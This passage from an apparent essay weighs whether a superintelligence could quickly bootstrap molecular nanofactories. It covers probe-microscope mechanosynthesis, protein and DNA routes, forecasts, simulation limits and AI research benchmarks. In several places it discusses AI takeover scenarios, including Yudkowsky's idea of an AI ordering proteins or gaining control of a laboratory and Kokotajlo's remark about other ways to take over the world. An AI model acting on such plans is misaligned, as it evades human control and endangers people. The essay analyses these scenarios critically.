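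CBN has not reported any moving parts. Drexler's molecular arm has about four million atoms, roughly 220,000 times as many as the X-shaped pattern. A moving part must also come loose from the surface it was built on, but all of CBN's carbon structures are still bonded to the chip.

Each tool works only once, so CBN's experimenters leave it behind and move on to a new molecule. In a nanofactory, the tool would recharge and return for the next step. Building Hall's arm would take at least five million tools, each a 49-atom molecule that delivers two atoms. One of CBN's microscopes can scan an area of ten by seven micrometres. If there is one usable tool in every square 100 nanometres wide, that area holds 7,000 tools, enough to deliver 14,000 carbon atoms. Chemists also make the tools by ordinary synthesis in flasks, so a machine that depended on them would be far from full closure.

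Running many probes at once would raise the output, and the company has taken a small step towards this. Barrera and colleagues made a millimetre-scale array of silicon probes about four micrometres apart. They examined several probes with an ordinary metal tip and found clean, flat ends, but did not use the array to build anything. At that spacing, one square millimetre holds 62,500 probes. If each placed 15 atoms per hour, together they would place ten million atoms in about 11 hours. They would produce 62,500 separate pieces of 160 atoms each, which another machine would have to join.

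Moving the chip as a whole also couldn't position all the probes correctly. CBN's chips typically sit at an angle of up to one degree to the surface below. This hardly matters for a single probe, but across a millimetre a one-degree tilt produces a height difference of 17 micrometres, while the experimenters adjust the depth of each approach in steps of 0.05 nanometres. Because the tools land at random, most probes would have no usable tool beneath them at any given moment. Each probe would need its own fine positioning system, or the chemists would have to find a way to arrange the tools in a regular grid and keep the whole array almost perfectly level.

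## How could the first self-copying machine be built?

A nanofactory would be well suited to building another nanofactory, but the first one has to be built with other tools. This is the bootstrapping problem. Probe microscopes can put atoms in chosen places, but they are slow and make frequent errors. Chemists can make trillions of small molecules but can't join them into an arbitrary machine, and the methods used in chip plants are too coarse to build a nanofactory.

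Merkle doubted that anyone could build even his simple molecular machine directly with existing tools. He thought engineers would first have to build a series of cruder machines, each easy enough to make with the previous one and good enough to make the next. Freitas and Merkle quote his comparison of this process to climbing a tall mountain from a series of base camps, with his machine as the last camp below the summit. Drexler suggested finding these machines by planning backwards. An engineer starts with the factory, asks what could build it, then what could build that, and continues until reaching something a laboratory can already make.

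The first machine is easier to build than its copies in one respect. Engineers have to build it only once, so the work can be slow and expensive, and people can check every step.

### Building directly with probe microscopes

Freitas and Merkle want to build with diamond from the start. The Nanofactory Collaboration divides the work into four capabilities: making parts by mechanosynthesis, assembling the parts under computer control, running millions of assembly lines in parallel, and designing and simulating the machines. A microscope would presumably build the first few parts, a second device would lift them off the surface and assemble them into an arm, and the arm would take over from the microscope and build more arms.

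Most of the effort so far has gone into the chemistry. In 2007 the Collaboration completed a three-year computer study of nine tools and 65 reaction sequences. According to the calculations, these reactions could build diamond, graphene and the tools themselves, and could recharge the tools after use. CBN's experiments used disposable tools, so they didn't test whether the reactions could build or recharge the tools. Moving parts are further off. Drexler's free design software can simulate a gear made of densely bonded atoms, but Mindplex's *Launching MSEP* (2025) notes that such gears exist only in simulation, because current chemistry can't make them.

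CBN's microscope is far too slow and unreliable to build an arm. At its estimated speed, building even Hall's simple arm would take decades. For a 50% chance of a perfect arm, no more than about one delivery in seven million could fail, but CBN's basic step fails about once in 15 attempts. Checking and repairing each step would make a higher failure rate tolerable, but taking the extra images would slow the work further.

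A superintelligence could design new tool molecules very quickly, but it would still have to wait for chemists or robots to make them, for pumps to produce an ultra-high vacuum (which often takes days), and for the probe to scan. It could shorten some of these waits by designing a better microscope, though it would first have to wait for someone to build one.

The publication list in Freitas and Merkle's *Nanofactory Roadmap* (2006) dates their full plan for this route to 2008, but they did not release it until 2025. The plan is therefore older than any of CBN's published experiments. The slow progress in between is weak evidence of what a large project could do, because the early effort was small. The Nanofactory Collaboration values all the time and equipment its members contributed at about $200,000 a year up to 2007 and $800,000 a year from 2008 to 2010.

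### Working up from proteins and DNA

Drexler's staged route begins with molecules that assemble themselves in water. In 1981 he proposed that designed proteins could serve as machinery for positioning reactive molecules. Each generation of machines would build the next from a stiffer material, and the last would work with diamond-like materials in a vacuum.

The stages are necessary because soft machines shake too much. *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* (Drexler, 2024) says that reactive molecules must come together with a precision of about 0.1 nanometres. A stiff diamond part strays by about 0.02 nanometres at room temperature. An arm a hundred times softer would stray ten times as far, or about 0.2 nanometres, twice Drexler's figure.

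Early machines could avoid this problem by handling bigger pieces. Most designs in Foresight Institute's *Molecular Manufacturing Architectures Report* (2023), the result of a two-day workshop, use blocks a few nanometres wide that chemists make in advance. Each block bonds only to matching blocks, so the machine can work in a liquid at room temperature and doesn't have to place the blocks very precisely.

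One design is a molecular printer. A liquid containing many copies of one block flows past the tip of a probe until a copy sticks to the tip. The probe carries the block to its place and holds it there until it bonds to its neighbours, while fresh liquid washes the spare copies away. The probe then pulls back, leaving the block behind, and the next kind of block flows in. An adapter on each block fixes its orientation, so the probe has to control only the block's position.

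Building with blocks would take far fewer steps. A block three nanometres wide contains roughly 2,700 atoms, so an arm as big as Drexler's, with four million atoms, would need only about 1,500 blocks. If each block took ten minutes, the printer would finish in about ten days. Half of the arms would be perfect even if one block in 2,200 went wrong. But an arm made of such blocks would probably be much less stiff than Drexler's. The workshop also left open whether any of its designs could produce working machines, such as motors, or only static structures, how the designs would detect errors, and which step would limit their speed.

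### What designed molecules can do so far

Protein design used to be the main obstacle on this route. A chain of 100 amino acids has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences (Tatsumi-Koga and Koga, *Protein engineering*, 2026), and designers have to find one that folds into a single useful shape. Until a few years ago, computers mostly supplied rough candidates for proteins that bind a chosen target, and laboratories improved them by screening huge numbers of variants. *De novo protein design* (2026) describes the method that has largely replaced this. One AI model generates a shape, a second finds a sequence that should fold into it, and a third, AlphaFold2, predicts how that sequence will fold, so researchers can discard bad designs before making them.

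AI models can also design small ring-shaped molecules that bind tightly to a protein, as Rettie, Juergens and colleagues (2025) showed in *Accurate de novo design of high-affinity protein-binding macrocycles using deep learning*. According to *Protein design and RNA design* (2025), many designs of these rings match the measured structures to within 0.1 nanometres. Drexler asks for this precision, but the figure applies only to the shape of a small molecule. A long arm made of many molecules would still bend and shake.

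Larger shapes are less predictable. In *Designing novel solenoid proteins with in silico evolution*, Pretorius, Nikov and colleagues (2025) tested 41 designs for long proteins built from repeating units. The designs made of helices consistently folded as intended, but those made of flat strands all failed at first, even though the researchers had used AlphaFold2 to help select them.

Enzymes are even harder to design, because a correct shape doesn't guarantee that the reaction happens. *Scaling Atomistic Protein Binder Design with Generative Pretraining and Test-Time Compute* (2026) reports a model that beat an earlier one on almost all of 41 enzyme-design tasks. A design counted as a success if a computer check found the active atoms in the right places and no collision with the target molecule, so these results don't show that the enzymes would work. *Do in-silico metrics filter designed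 enzymes for catalysis?* (2026) examines whether computed scores can pick out the designs that work. The recent successes it cites include enzymes that use water to split molecules and enzymes for the Kemp elimination, a standard test reaction that breaks open a ring.

DNA is easier to design because its strands pair by simple rules. In DNA origami, short strands fold a long one into a planned shape. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) lists boxes, gears and rotors among the results, and notes that even a tiny batch contains about a trillion copies. At a typical size, those copies weigh about eight micrograms altogether. A builder made this way would start as a trillion machines instead of one, which would save 40 doublings. But a flat DNA sheet has only about 200 places where chemists can attach a chosen part, and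 these are six or seven nanometres apart, much farther than the distance between atoms.

Some DNA structures can copy themselves in a limited sense. In 2017 a team led by Nadrian Seeman and Paul Chaikin at New York University reported a pattern of DNA tiles that doubled in number with each cycle of heating and ultraviolet light, giving more than seven million copies in 24 cycles. The experimenters supplied the finished tiles, so the system copied only their arrangement and had almost no closure. *Dynamic Control of DNA Origami Self-Assembly by Transcriptional Modules* (2026) is part of newer work on structures that use chemical energy to assemble and disassemble repeatedly. These structures don't copy themselves, but a builder needs something like this ability, because many older DNA devices settle into a low-energy state and stop.

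| Function | What designed molecules can do | What a self-copying machine needs |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | Grip one chosen target | Grip a part, carry it and release it on command |
| Catalysis | Carry out one reaction on any molecule that fits | Carry out many reactions, each at the site its instructions specify |
| Motion | Rotate or change shape | Move an arm to any position and hold it there |
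| Assembly | Form boxes and gears from strands that chemists supply | Make its own blocks and moving parts |
| Copying | Repeat a pattern in finished tiles | Copy the whole machine from simple feedstock |

Programmable positioning is probably the most important gap. An enzyme acts wherever its target fits, so building a different product usually takes a different enzyme. A machine that could move one reactive tool to any site could follow different instructions to build many products, including its own parts.

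In *The slow road to digital matter*, Richard Jones (2025) doubts that better design will be enough. He argues that cells work by principles suited to warm water, where molecules constantly collide, surfaces stick together and inertia is negligible. Proteins change shape and assemble themselves under these conditions, whereas Drexler's stiff machines follow ordinary mechanical engineering. Jones listed six practical obstacles to such machines in 2005, and he sees little progress on them since.

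His argument is strongest for the step from soft to stiff machines. Success with proteins doesn't show this step will work, because a protein machine generally needs water and the final factory needs a vacuum. Some intermediate machine would have to work in both, or make parts in water that still fit together once dry. Drexler agrees that the route is long. He says AI has unblocked it, but he expects several more generations of materials and devices after proteins, with design as the bottleneck.

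### How long the stages might take

If design takes no time at all, the length of the staged route is roughly

total time = machine generations × rounds per generation × time per round

A round means making a version of the machine and testing it. Drexler gives no exact number of generations, so the values in the table are only illustrations.

| Case | Generations | Rounds in each | Time per round | Total |
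|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every design works the first time | 5 | 1 | 1 week | 5 weeks |
| Moderate trial and error | 5 | 10 | 3 weeks | 2.9 years |
| Heavy trial and error | 8 | 20 | 6 weeks | 18 years |

Testing a thousand versions at once would reduce the number of rounds but wouldn't shorten each round. The generations would still have to be built in sequence, since nobody can test a machine before the machine that builds it exists. Simulation might replace some test rounds, but the solenoid proteins that failed are a reason not to assume that each generation would need only one.

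Later rounds could be faster because better machines build faster. If the time per round halves with each generation, the middle case takes 58 weeks instead of 150. The first generation takes up more than half of those 58 weeks, when the builders still depend on ordinary laboratories.

### Ordering the parts from commercial laboratories

In Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario, an AI follows the staged route at great speed by ordering custom proteins and having somebody mix them. Companies already make such proteins, and tools exist for predicting how a protein folds. Ventura adds that some laboratories now use software and robots to plan and carry out materials experiments, which makes it more plausible that an AI could do the work without a human helper. Nobody has a design for proteins that would form the first crude machine. Yudkowsky guessed that his scenario would take a week from the moment the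 AI could work out how proteins fold. AlphaFold2 has been openly available since 2021 and predicts many folds well, but the functions in the right-hand column of the table of designed molecules are still missing. This shows that predicting folds was a small part of the problem, but it doesn't refute his guess, because no superintelligence has tried.

The waits are hard to fit into a week. If the route has five generations, each has only about 34 hours for manufacture, delivery and testing, and a single three-day order would use up nearly half the week. An AI could order thousands of designs at once, or avoid shipping by gaining control of a laboratory, but the chemical synthesis and the assembly in water would still take time. Mail order also helps only with the first generation, because no company sells the stiffer parts that later generations need, and the machines would have to make them.

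### Starting with living things

Living cells already copy themselves from simple nutrients, and industry grows engineered cells in large tanks to make proteins and drugs. An AI could therefore start with engineered organisms, which multiply quickly, and use them to build harder machines later.

Suppose a superintelligence designed insect-sized creatures that doubled in number every two days. With enough food, one gram of them would grow to a million tonnes in 40 doublings, or 80 days. They would need well over a million tonnes of food, and someone would have to deliver most of it in the last week.

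Growth would be the easy part. The creatures would also have to follow instructions for new tasks, and nobody knows how to write that ability into DNA. Tiny bodies can't operate most existing equipment, and larger animals reproduce more slowly. One suggestion is that small creatures could merge into big ones through something like metamorphosis. Some amoebae gather by the thousand into a single slug-like body a few millimetres long, but that is very far from a worker with hands and a trainable brain.

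Each test would take at least as long as the animal takes to develop. If a design flaw shows only in the adult and the adult takes a week to grow, each round of testing takes more than a week, however quickly the AI can rewrite the DNA. Single cells could be tested faster but could do less.

Engineered organisms would also leave the hardest step undone. Cells can make bone, shell and even glass, but their molecular machinery works in water and can't carry out Drexler's chemistry in a vacuum. The Foresight workshop considered an artificial ribosome, which could help with that step if it joined stiffer building blocks than amino acids. Engineered cells could then make the early machines cheaply, and the rest of the work would follow Drexler's staged route. Alternatively, the organisms could help to build ordinary factories, and the hardware would then grow without molecular manufacturing.

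### When experts expect it

In 1991 Drexler and two co-authors asked when molecular nanotechnology would arrive and answered, according to Ventura, "No one knows." In 2004 Freitas and Merkle thought an assembler could plausibly be developed in one to two decades, and reported that most estimates ranged from one to four decades. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, according to Jones, expected "full molecular nanotechnology" by about 2025, a few years before superhuman AI. Freitas and Merkle's own range ended in 2024, so both forecasts were too early.

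The people who made these judgements knew the proposals well, and many of them wanted the technology to succeed. Freitas and Merkle argued that a good published design would speed up the work, but they did not say how much money or effort their estimate assumed. Open Philanthropy later found little consensus on whether atomically precise manufacturing is feasible, how to develop it, or when it might arrive, if ever.

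Ben Snodin, who researched the subject at Rethink Priorities, made the most detailed recent estimate of when advanced nanotechnology might arrive. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* reports his guess of a 4 to 5 percent chance by 2040. He defines the technology roughly as a system that makes its own weight in high-performance products every three days, at $1,000 per kilogram or less. He put the chance that such technology is possible at all at 20 to 70 percent, and stressed that his numbers were unstable.

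Snodin's total has two parts. He gave a 1 to 2 percent chance that the technology arrives by 2040 without transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. For the case where such AI comes first, he multiplied three guesses:

16% (transformative AI by 2040) × 50% (the technology is possible) × 40% (the AI develops it by 2040) ≈ 3%

The first number matters most now, because he made the estimate in 2022 or earlier. With a 90 percent chance of transformative AI by 2040 and the other two numbers unchanged, the estimate becomes 18 percent. Even that may be too low, because earlier AI would have more years to do the work, which should also raise the 40 percent.

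Prediction markets give higher figures. In May 2026, Manifold's *Will complex atomically precise manufacturing systems be developed before 2040?* stood at 41 percent. The question uses Snodin's definition of a less demanding technology, which does not have to be cheap. He gave that technology about a 50 percent chance of being possible, so anyone who accepted both numbers would have to be about 82 percent sure that it will be developed before 2040 if it is possible. *Will consequential atomically precise manufacturing systems be developed before 2030?*, which covers the cheap, high-output version, stood at 13 percent. Both markets use play money and had attracted very little trading, so one or two enthusiasts could have set the price.

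Snodin's 40 percent estimate is the most relevant to the hardware argument because it assumes that powerful AI already exists. But its deadline is 2040, which could give that AI many years. None of these estimates gives a probability that a superintelligence could build the first machine within weeks.

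## Can faster thinking replace laboratory trial and error?

A superintelligence would have to find out whether its designs for a first molecular machine work, whichever route it took. Engineers usually build a version, test it, work out what went wrong and try again. Yudkowsky and Soares think a mind at least 10,000 times faster than a human one could skip most of these rounds by learning more from existing data, choosing better tests, running many at once, and preferring parts whose behaviour is easy to predict. Sceptics answer that unwanted reactions, dirty surfaces and faulty instruments show up only in the laboratory, and that nobody can solve a problem before discovering it.

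### How much time thinking alone can save

Suppose a share f of a research programme is waiting that no amount of thought can shorten, such as pumping the air out of a vacuum chamber. If thinking becomes s times as fast, the programme as a whole speeds up by

speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

If a project spends a fraction f of its time waiting, making thinking s times as fast speeds up the whole project by a factor of less than 1/f, however large s becomes. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much extra processors can speed up a program. Suppose a project lasts 20 years, 30 percent of which is waiting. If thinking becomes 10,000 times as fast, the 14 years of thinking shrink to about 12 hours, but the six years of waiting remain.

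| Share of waiting | Greatest possible speed-up | Shortest time for a 20-year programme |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 10 years |
| 30% | 3.3 times | 6 years |
| 10% | 10 times | 2 years |
| 1% | 100 times | 10 weeks |
| 0.1% | 1,000 times | 1 week |

To finish this programme in four weeks by thought alone, waiting would have to make up less than 0.4 percent of it.

Nobody has measured f for mechanosynthesis, but CBN's history gives some idea of how hard it is to estimate. The success rates in the company's papers rest on fewer than 800 attempts. At eight images per attempt, the scanning would have taken about four days if each image took one minute, or six weeks if each took ten. Yet Canadian Bank Note bought the company in 2017, and the results appeared in 2025 and 2026. Most of the intervening years must have gone into building instruments, making tool molecules, preparing surfaces,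 and unreported failures. A superintelligence could have done some of that work in seconds, but it could not have sped up the rest, such as cleaning the silicon tips, which took up to a month each.

A lack of people and equipment caused some of the delays in past programmes, such as the Nanofactory Collaboration. A well-funded project could avoid those delays.

The formula treats the waiting time as fixed, which proponents dispute. Six years is about 104 rounds of three weeks each. If simulation made nine in ten of those rounds unnecessary, the remaining ten would take about seven months. If the AI could run all ten at once, they would take three weeks. The dispute is therefore mostly about how many rounds simulation can replace and how many of the others have to wait for an earlier result.

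### What went wrong with diamond

In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), the computational physicist titotal reviewed the progress of the Nanofactory Collaboration's plan to build with diamond. The Collaboration had expected to have mechanosynthesis, programmable assembly and mass parallel production working by 2023, and commercial nanofactories by 2030. As far as titotal could tell, every publication the Collaboration listed was theoretical.

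One of them studied a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on diamond. The tool is too small to grip the carbon and let go, so it has to bond to the carbon, bring it to the surface so that it bonds there too, and then pull until something breaks. titotal compares this to laying a brick by gluing it to your hand, gluing it to the wall, and ripping your hand away.

According to the calculations, attaching the carbon to the diamond releases about 3 electronvolts, and pulling the tool away takes about 5. The machine can supply that energy, but tearing the carbon off the diamond again takes less energy than leaving it there. In a simulation of the movement, a tool with germanium atoms left its carbon behind only once in five tries, and a version with silicon atoms never did. In a later, more advanced simulation, much the same germanium tool worked every time, which titotal thought very unlikely.

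Moriarty's group never got far enough to try the reaction, so no experiment settled the matter. He told titotal that ten months of work on diamond had produced only a few blurry images. Part of the problem was repairing the probe. On silicon, an experimenter can restore a damaged tip by pushing it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so the group had to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it there, and bring it back. Good diamond surfaces are also difficult to prepare, whereas silicon only needs heating. After about a year the group turned to silicon and had more success, including making a tiny switch that a probe could flip by mechanical force.

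This is good evidence that years of calculation can fail to reveal the obstacle that stops a project. titotal thinks such practical problems are easy for theorists to miss and almost impossible to predict without expertise in the field. But a superintelligence would presumably have that expertise. Diamond's hardness was well known, and a mind that had absorbed everything written about probe microscopes might have foreseen the difficulty.

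CBN's way around the tip problem also helps the proponents' case. Swapping the roles of tip and sample was mainly a clever idea, and a faster thinker might have had it in 2008, though it still took a great deal of laboratory work to implement.

### Which objections the experiments have overtaken

In 2023 titotal called research on diamond mechanosynthesis "fairly dead" and guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all. Moriarty said that nobody had yet used a scanning probe to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. As of 2026, some of these statements are out of date.

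| Objection in 2023 | Results by 2026 | What nobody has shown |
|---|---|---|
| Placing one pair of carbon atoms on a surface had proved too hard | Cowie and colleagues placed pairs on silicon with high yields | The same reaction on diamond |
| Probes had not built anything three-dimensional | A second pair extended the first into a four-carbon chain that stands above the surface | A rigid framework or a moving part |
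| Tools would stick to each other or steal each other's hydrogen | Legs anchor the tools to a surface, well apart from each other | Reusable tools working close together |
| The tool would tear its carbon away again | The carbon usually stayed on a prepared surface | Error rates low enough for a factory |

Some sceptics make a broader argument against stiff molecular machines. They say a selective reaction needs something like an enzyme, which grips its target by changing shape, but anything flexible enough to do that shakes too much for a machine to position it accurately. They add that a rigid arm could not detect whether the reaction had happened.

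The CBN experiments refute both Smalley's version of this argument and its general form, because the tools have stiff cages and still usually carry out the intended reaction. The experimenters can tell that a reaction has happened because the tool's apparent height and the image it produces both change. But they detect these changes with a large microscope, and nobody has built such a sensor small enough for a molecular factory.

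The same sceptics raise problems that the experiments don't address. Dry parts a few nanometres apart tend to clump together, tiny vacuum chambers would leak whenever material passed in or out, and a diamond product would have to detach from the machine that made it. These objections are strongest against microscopic machines that operate in air or water, as in Yudkowsky's bacteria scenario. An enclosed factory could use one large vacuum system for all its machines. Defenders also reply that the sceptics consider one change to biology at a time, while a real design could make several changes that solve each other's problems.

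Yudkowsky replied to titotal that he now prefers the term "covalently bonded" bacteria to "diamondoid", because the older term makes people worry about the lack of a known way to build diamond. The change avoids the narrowest objection, but a commenter called Muireall pointed out that diamond's main attraction was its stiffness, which is supposed to let machines work predictably. Softer machines would behave more like cells, with parts that drift, steps that succeed only some of the time, and systems for repair. Their behaviour would probably also be harder to calculate in advance.

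### What simulation can predict

The laws that govern chemistry are known, so in principle a computer could predict any reaction. In practice, exact solutions are out of reach for all but the smallest systems, because every electron affects every other. The most widely used approximation, density functional theory (DFT), works with the overall density of electrons instead of tracking each one's relation to all the others. Its cost grows roughly with the cube of the number of atoms, N:

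cost ∝ N³

Doubling the number of atoms therefore makes a DFT calculation take eight times as long. If 100 atoms take an hour, 1,000 take six weeks, and the four million atoms of Drexler's molecular arm would take about seven billion years. With the coupled-cluster method, which chemists often use as a standard of accuracy, computing time grows with the seventh power of the number of atoms. A thousand times as much computing would allow ten times as many atoms with DFT, but fewer than three times as many with coupled cluster.

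Simulating a whole arm doesn't require treating every atom this way. Cowie and colleagues used DFT for the atoms near the reaction and a method that takes less computation for the rest. For gears and bearings, engineers can use much simpler models that treat bonds as springs, as long as the parts are stiff enough and move slowly enough that no bonds break. A superintelligence could probably design much of a factory's machinery with such models. The chemistry that makes the parts is harder to predict because it involves breaking bonds.

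The basic forms of DFT also miss the weak attractions between surfaces that touch without bonding. These attractions matter a great deal for bearings and parts that might clump together. Chemists routinely add a correction for them, and the CBN calculations include one, so this is not the fundamental limit that sceptics sometimes claim. The corrections are also approximate, so they reduce the errors but don't eliminate them.

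Small errors in energy can have large effects. A reaction has to get over an energy barrier, and at a given temperature its rate depends exponentially on the barrier's height:

rate ∝ e^(−barrier / (k × temperature))

Here k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, an error of 0.2 electronvolts in the barrier changes the predicted rate by a factor of about 2,300, and an error of 0.3 electronvolts changes it by a factor of about 110,000.

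CBN's carbon tool is an example of this, because the carbon bonds almost equally strongly to the tool and the chip. Blue and colleagues calculated a difference of 0.03 electronvolts between the two bonds, while Cowie and colleagues, using another version of the calculation, got 0.06. In both calculations the bond to the chip was weaker, which suggests that the carbon should leave with the tool. In the experiment, however, it nearly always stayed on the prepared chip. A fuller simulation of the whole movement did give the right result, but Cowie and colleagues published it together with the experiment, so it wasn't a prediction made in advance.

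A designer can work with less accurate calculations by choosing reactions whose energy barriers are much lower than those of the unwanted alternatives. If two reactions compete on otherwise equal terms at room temperature, the unwanted one is a hundred million times rarer when its barrier is about 0.48 electronvolts higher. If the calculations can be off by 0.3 electronvolts, the designer can look for a pair with a predicted gap of 0.8. The tool for removing silicon, which worked in every attempt, is a small success for this approach. Changing one atom in the tool widened the gap between the two bonds from 0.03 to 0.30 electronvolts, which Blue and colleagues had expected to favour removal.

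This is probably the best experimental evidence for the proponents. However, it concerns a single reaction, and a factory might need some reactions that lack a wide gap.

### Learned force fields

Faster methods are improving quickly. A learned force field is a machine-learning model trained on the results of many quantum calculations to estimate the forces between atoms with a tiny fraction of the computing. *Reliable and Efficient Automated Transition-State Searches with Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2026) tested six fast methods, most of them learned force fields, on 58 reactions, from small organic molecules to metal catalysts. Each search looked for the transition state, the highest point on the easiest path from the starting molecules to the products. The study concluded that such searches can come close to the accuracy of density functional theory (DFT) with much less computing.

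Learned force fields did worse on a harder test. *Global properties of the energy landscape* (Cărare, Thiemann and colleagues, 2025) used DFT to map the stable shapes of several small molecules and the transition states that connect them, then checked whether learned force fields could reproduce the maps. Every model missed more than half of the transition states, and the models also produced stable structures that don't exist in the DFT calculations.

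The two results are compatible. The path-finding methods in the 2026 study start from a reaction the chemist already has in mind. Finding a side reaction nobody has thought of requires something closer to a full map of the possible reactions, and the models in the 2025 study did badly at that. Those models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

Reactions on surfaces are also difficult to model because small differences in structure can change the result. *Systematic Fine-Tuning of MACE Interatomic Potentials for Catalysis* (2026) reports that one model got a barrier wrong by an extra 0.2 electronvolts because it had rotated a molecule by more than 40 degrees before the reaction began. Its transition state was almost identical to those of the other models. When a single model calculated energies for the structures that different models had found, the barriers still differed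 by 0.3 electronvolts. An error in the atoms' starting positions can therefore affect the barrier as much as an error in the energy.

Learned models also depend on their training data. AlphaFold2 had a database of well over 100,000 experimentally measured protein structures, whereas mechanosynthesis has fewer than 800 counted attempts on silicon. A superintelligence could generate training data from more accurate quantum calculations on small clusters of atoms, and it might find regularities that people have missed. It would still need experiments to check that these patterns hold for larger systems, though perhaps far fewer than human chemists would run.

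Even a perfect simulation covers only what the modeller includes. Cowie and colleagues suggest that when the carbon tool took a hydrogen atom by mistake, the tool may have bent sideways, the hydrogen may have crossed the gap by quantum tunnelling, or their aim may have been off. Each explanation calls for a different remedy. Another 11 of their 351 attempts ended in one-off results for which they could identify no cause.

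The microscope can also disturb the atoms. When Blue and colleagues removed several silicon atoms from one area, the neighbouring atoms sometimes rearranged. In one case this seemed to happen during a scan, perhaps because of the microscope's current and electric field. A simulation would have to include the microscope as well as the chip to predict such an effect.

### Getting more from each experiment

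A faster mind can also save time by choosing its tests well. Suppose an experiment fails and there are 1,000 equally likely explanations. Checking them one at a time would take about 500 tests on average. If each test instead rules out half of the remaining explanations, ten are enough to find the right one (2¹⁰ is 1,024). All ten could run at the same time if they were planned so that none depended on another's result.

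This gain could be enormous, but only if the right explanation is among the 1,000. A superintelligence would presumably write a longer and better list than any human team. But if the cause is something nobody recorded, such as a colleague accidentally contaminating the samples (titotal's example), the tests will rule out every explanation on the list and the search will have to start again.

Parallel tests have a similar weakness. If each design has an independent 5 percent chance of working, an engineer who tries them one by one needs 20 attempts on average. Testing 45 at once gives a 90 percent chance that at least one works in the first round. But the designs may all depend on the same mistaken assumption about the surface, in which case the engineer learns little more from 45 failures than from one. An AI could guard against this by making the designs as different as possible, but it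 would then need more kinds of tools and equipment.

### What today's AI systems suggest

Current AI is already extremely good at physics calculations. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less. One required finding the shape of disturbances in a fluid flowing over a flat plate, which meant setting up and running a three-dimensional simulation without any hints. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right, at an average cost of under three dollars each. Without internet access, it got 92 percent right.

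But these were what the physicists call "turn-the-crank" problems, in which the solver extends a known result with known techniques. Chandra and colleagues point out that such a calculation comes late in research, after somebody has developed a theory, asked a good question, and turned that question into something calculable. As of October 2026, autonomous agents had solved major open problems in mathematics but had produced no comparable breakthrough in theoretical physics.

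You, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierPhysics*, tested more of the research process. They asked 42 physicists to turn their own past projects, which had taken an average of about 270 days, into 56 tasks. An AI agent received a short brief like one a supervisor might give, and had to read the literature, plan the work, carry it out and write a paper. The test covered 22 models, and each configuration tried every task three times. The best configuration passed 46 of its 168 runs, or 27 percent.

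A pass required correct numbers and a paper that met every essential requirement the physicist had set, so 27 percent is a strong result for work of this length. The reasons for failure are more relevant here. When the physicists reviewed GPT-6 Astra's attempts, they found that careless reasoning and a lack of expert intuition were bigger weaknesses than gaps in knowledge or errors in execution. Epoch AI found similar weaknesses in November 2026, when it gave six recent models tasks from its own work. The models tended to rely on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

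Those are bad habits for laboratory research, where progress often depends on noticing that a result looks slightly wrong. They are weaker evidence about a superintelligence, which by definition would be better at this than the best human scientists. But today's results suggest that an AI can be much better at calculating than at deciding what to calculate. They also don't measure how well AI handles real equipment, because even the experimental tasks in *FrontierPhysics* ran on a computer, with any necessary data supplied.

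Autonomous laboratories, in which software plans experiments and robots carry them out, come closer to the conditions a nanotechnology project would face. In 2023 the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Other chemists argued that its software had misread many of the measurements and that none of the compounds was new. The robots had sped up the synthesis, but people still had to identify the products. More recent systems, such as the one at Oak Ridge, handle single molecules, but their microscopes still limit how fast they can work.

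### How long would a million superintelligences need?

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo accepted much of what titotal said about human research but thought it missed the main question of whether a million superintelligences could develop a nanofactory in a few years or less. If they needed ten years, he thought, they would probably have better ways to take over the world.

Kokotajlo and titotal agreed on more than their conclusions suggest. Both put the chance that physics allows some self-copying machine, made of any material, that is more impressive than existing life at 95 percent or higher. For a machine made of diamond, Kokotajlo guessed 80 percent and titotal at most 10. Kokotajlo also gave about even odds that something like a very powerful nanofactory will appear, but only 5 percent that it will be made of diamond.

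According to titotal, if the AIs used human technicians, the work would go at a human pace. Avoiding that would require a specialised automated laboratory, which would itself need human labour to build and probably take more than a few years. Kokotajlo replied that technicians who only follow instructions needn't slow the research down much. He thought the automated laboratory might take less than a year with a whole country's cooperation, and no more than a few years.

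Kokotajlo's general argument is that nobody knows how many experiments it would take to develop molecular manufacturing, so forecasters should spread their probability over many orders of magnitude. A million superintelligences could do vastly more than the handful of people who have worked on the problem so far, and it would be surprising if the number of experiments required were always slightly more than they could manage. This is a good reason not to be confident that they would fail, but it gives much less support to the claim that they would succeed within weeks, because adding more minds doesn't shorten an experiment with a fixed duration.

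Ben Snodin, who forecast a few percent chance of advanced nanotechnology by 2040, took a middle position in the same discussion. He expected molecular manufacturing to arrive relatively late among the technologies that powerful AI develops, because it seems so hard. He added that it might still arrive soon if AI speeds up everything else.

### The estimates nobody has made

All of these numbers are guesses, as both sides admit. In July 2026 Jean-Stanislas Denain and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued that this is typical of debates about AI and future technology. Researchers have put a lot of work into how capable AI might become, but very little into how hard particular technologies are to develop. Denain and Ho propose a study in three steps:

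1. Choose one technology and define it concretely.
2. State the assumptions about AI, such as how many systems there are, how fast they run, and what physical equipment they control.
3. Estimate how long those systems would take, or what resources they would need.

The method builds on exploratory engineering, which looks for a plausible way to build something long before anyone can do it. In 1903, for example, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that rockets with liquid fuel could reach space, 41 years before one did. Denain and Ho concede that they picked their examples from the successes. *Nanosystems* is exploratory engineering too, but it doesn't cover how long AIs with given abilities would need to build what it describes. Denain and Ho know of only one public study that adds explicit assumptions about AI, Damon Binder's analysis of fast-growing solar power.

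A superintelligence may be impossible to model, so Denain and Ho suggest first studying something easier to picture, such as a billion AIs that each match the best human experts. If those AIs could build molecular factories within a few years, smarter ones surely could too. If they probably couldn't, the study would at least identify what extra ability a superintelligence would need.

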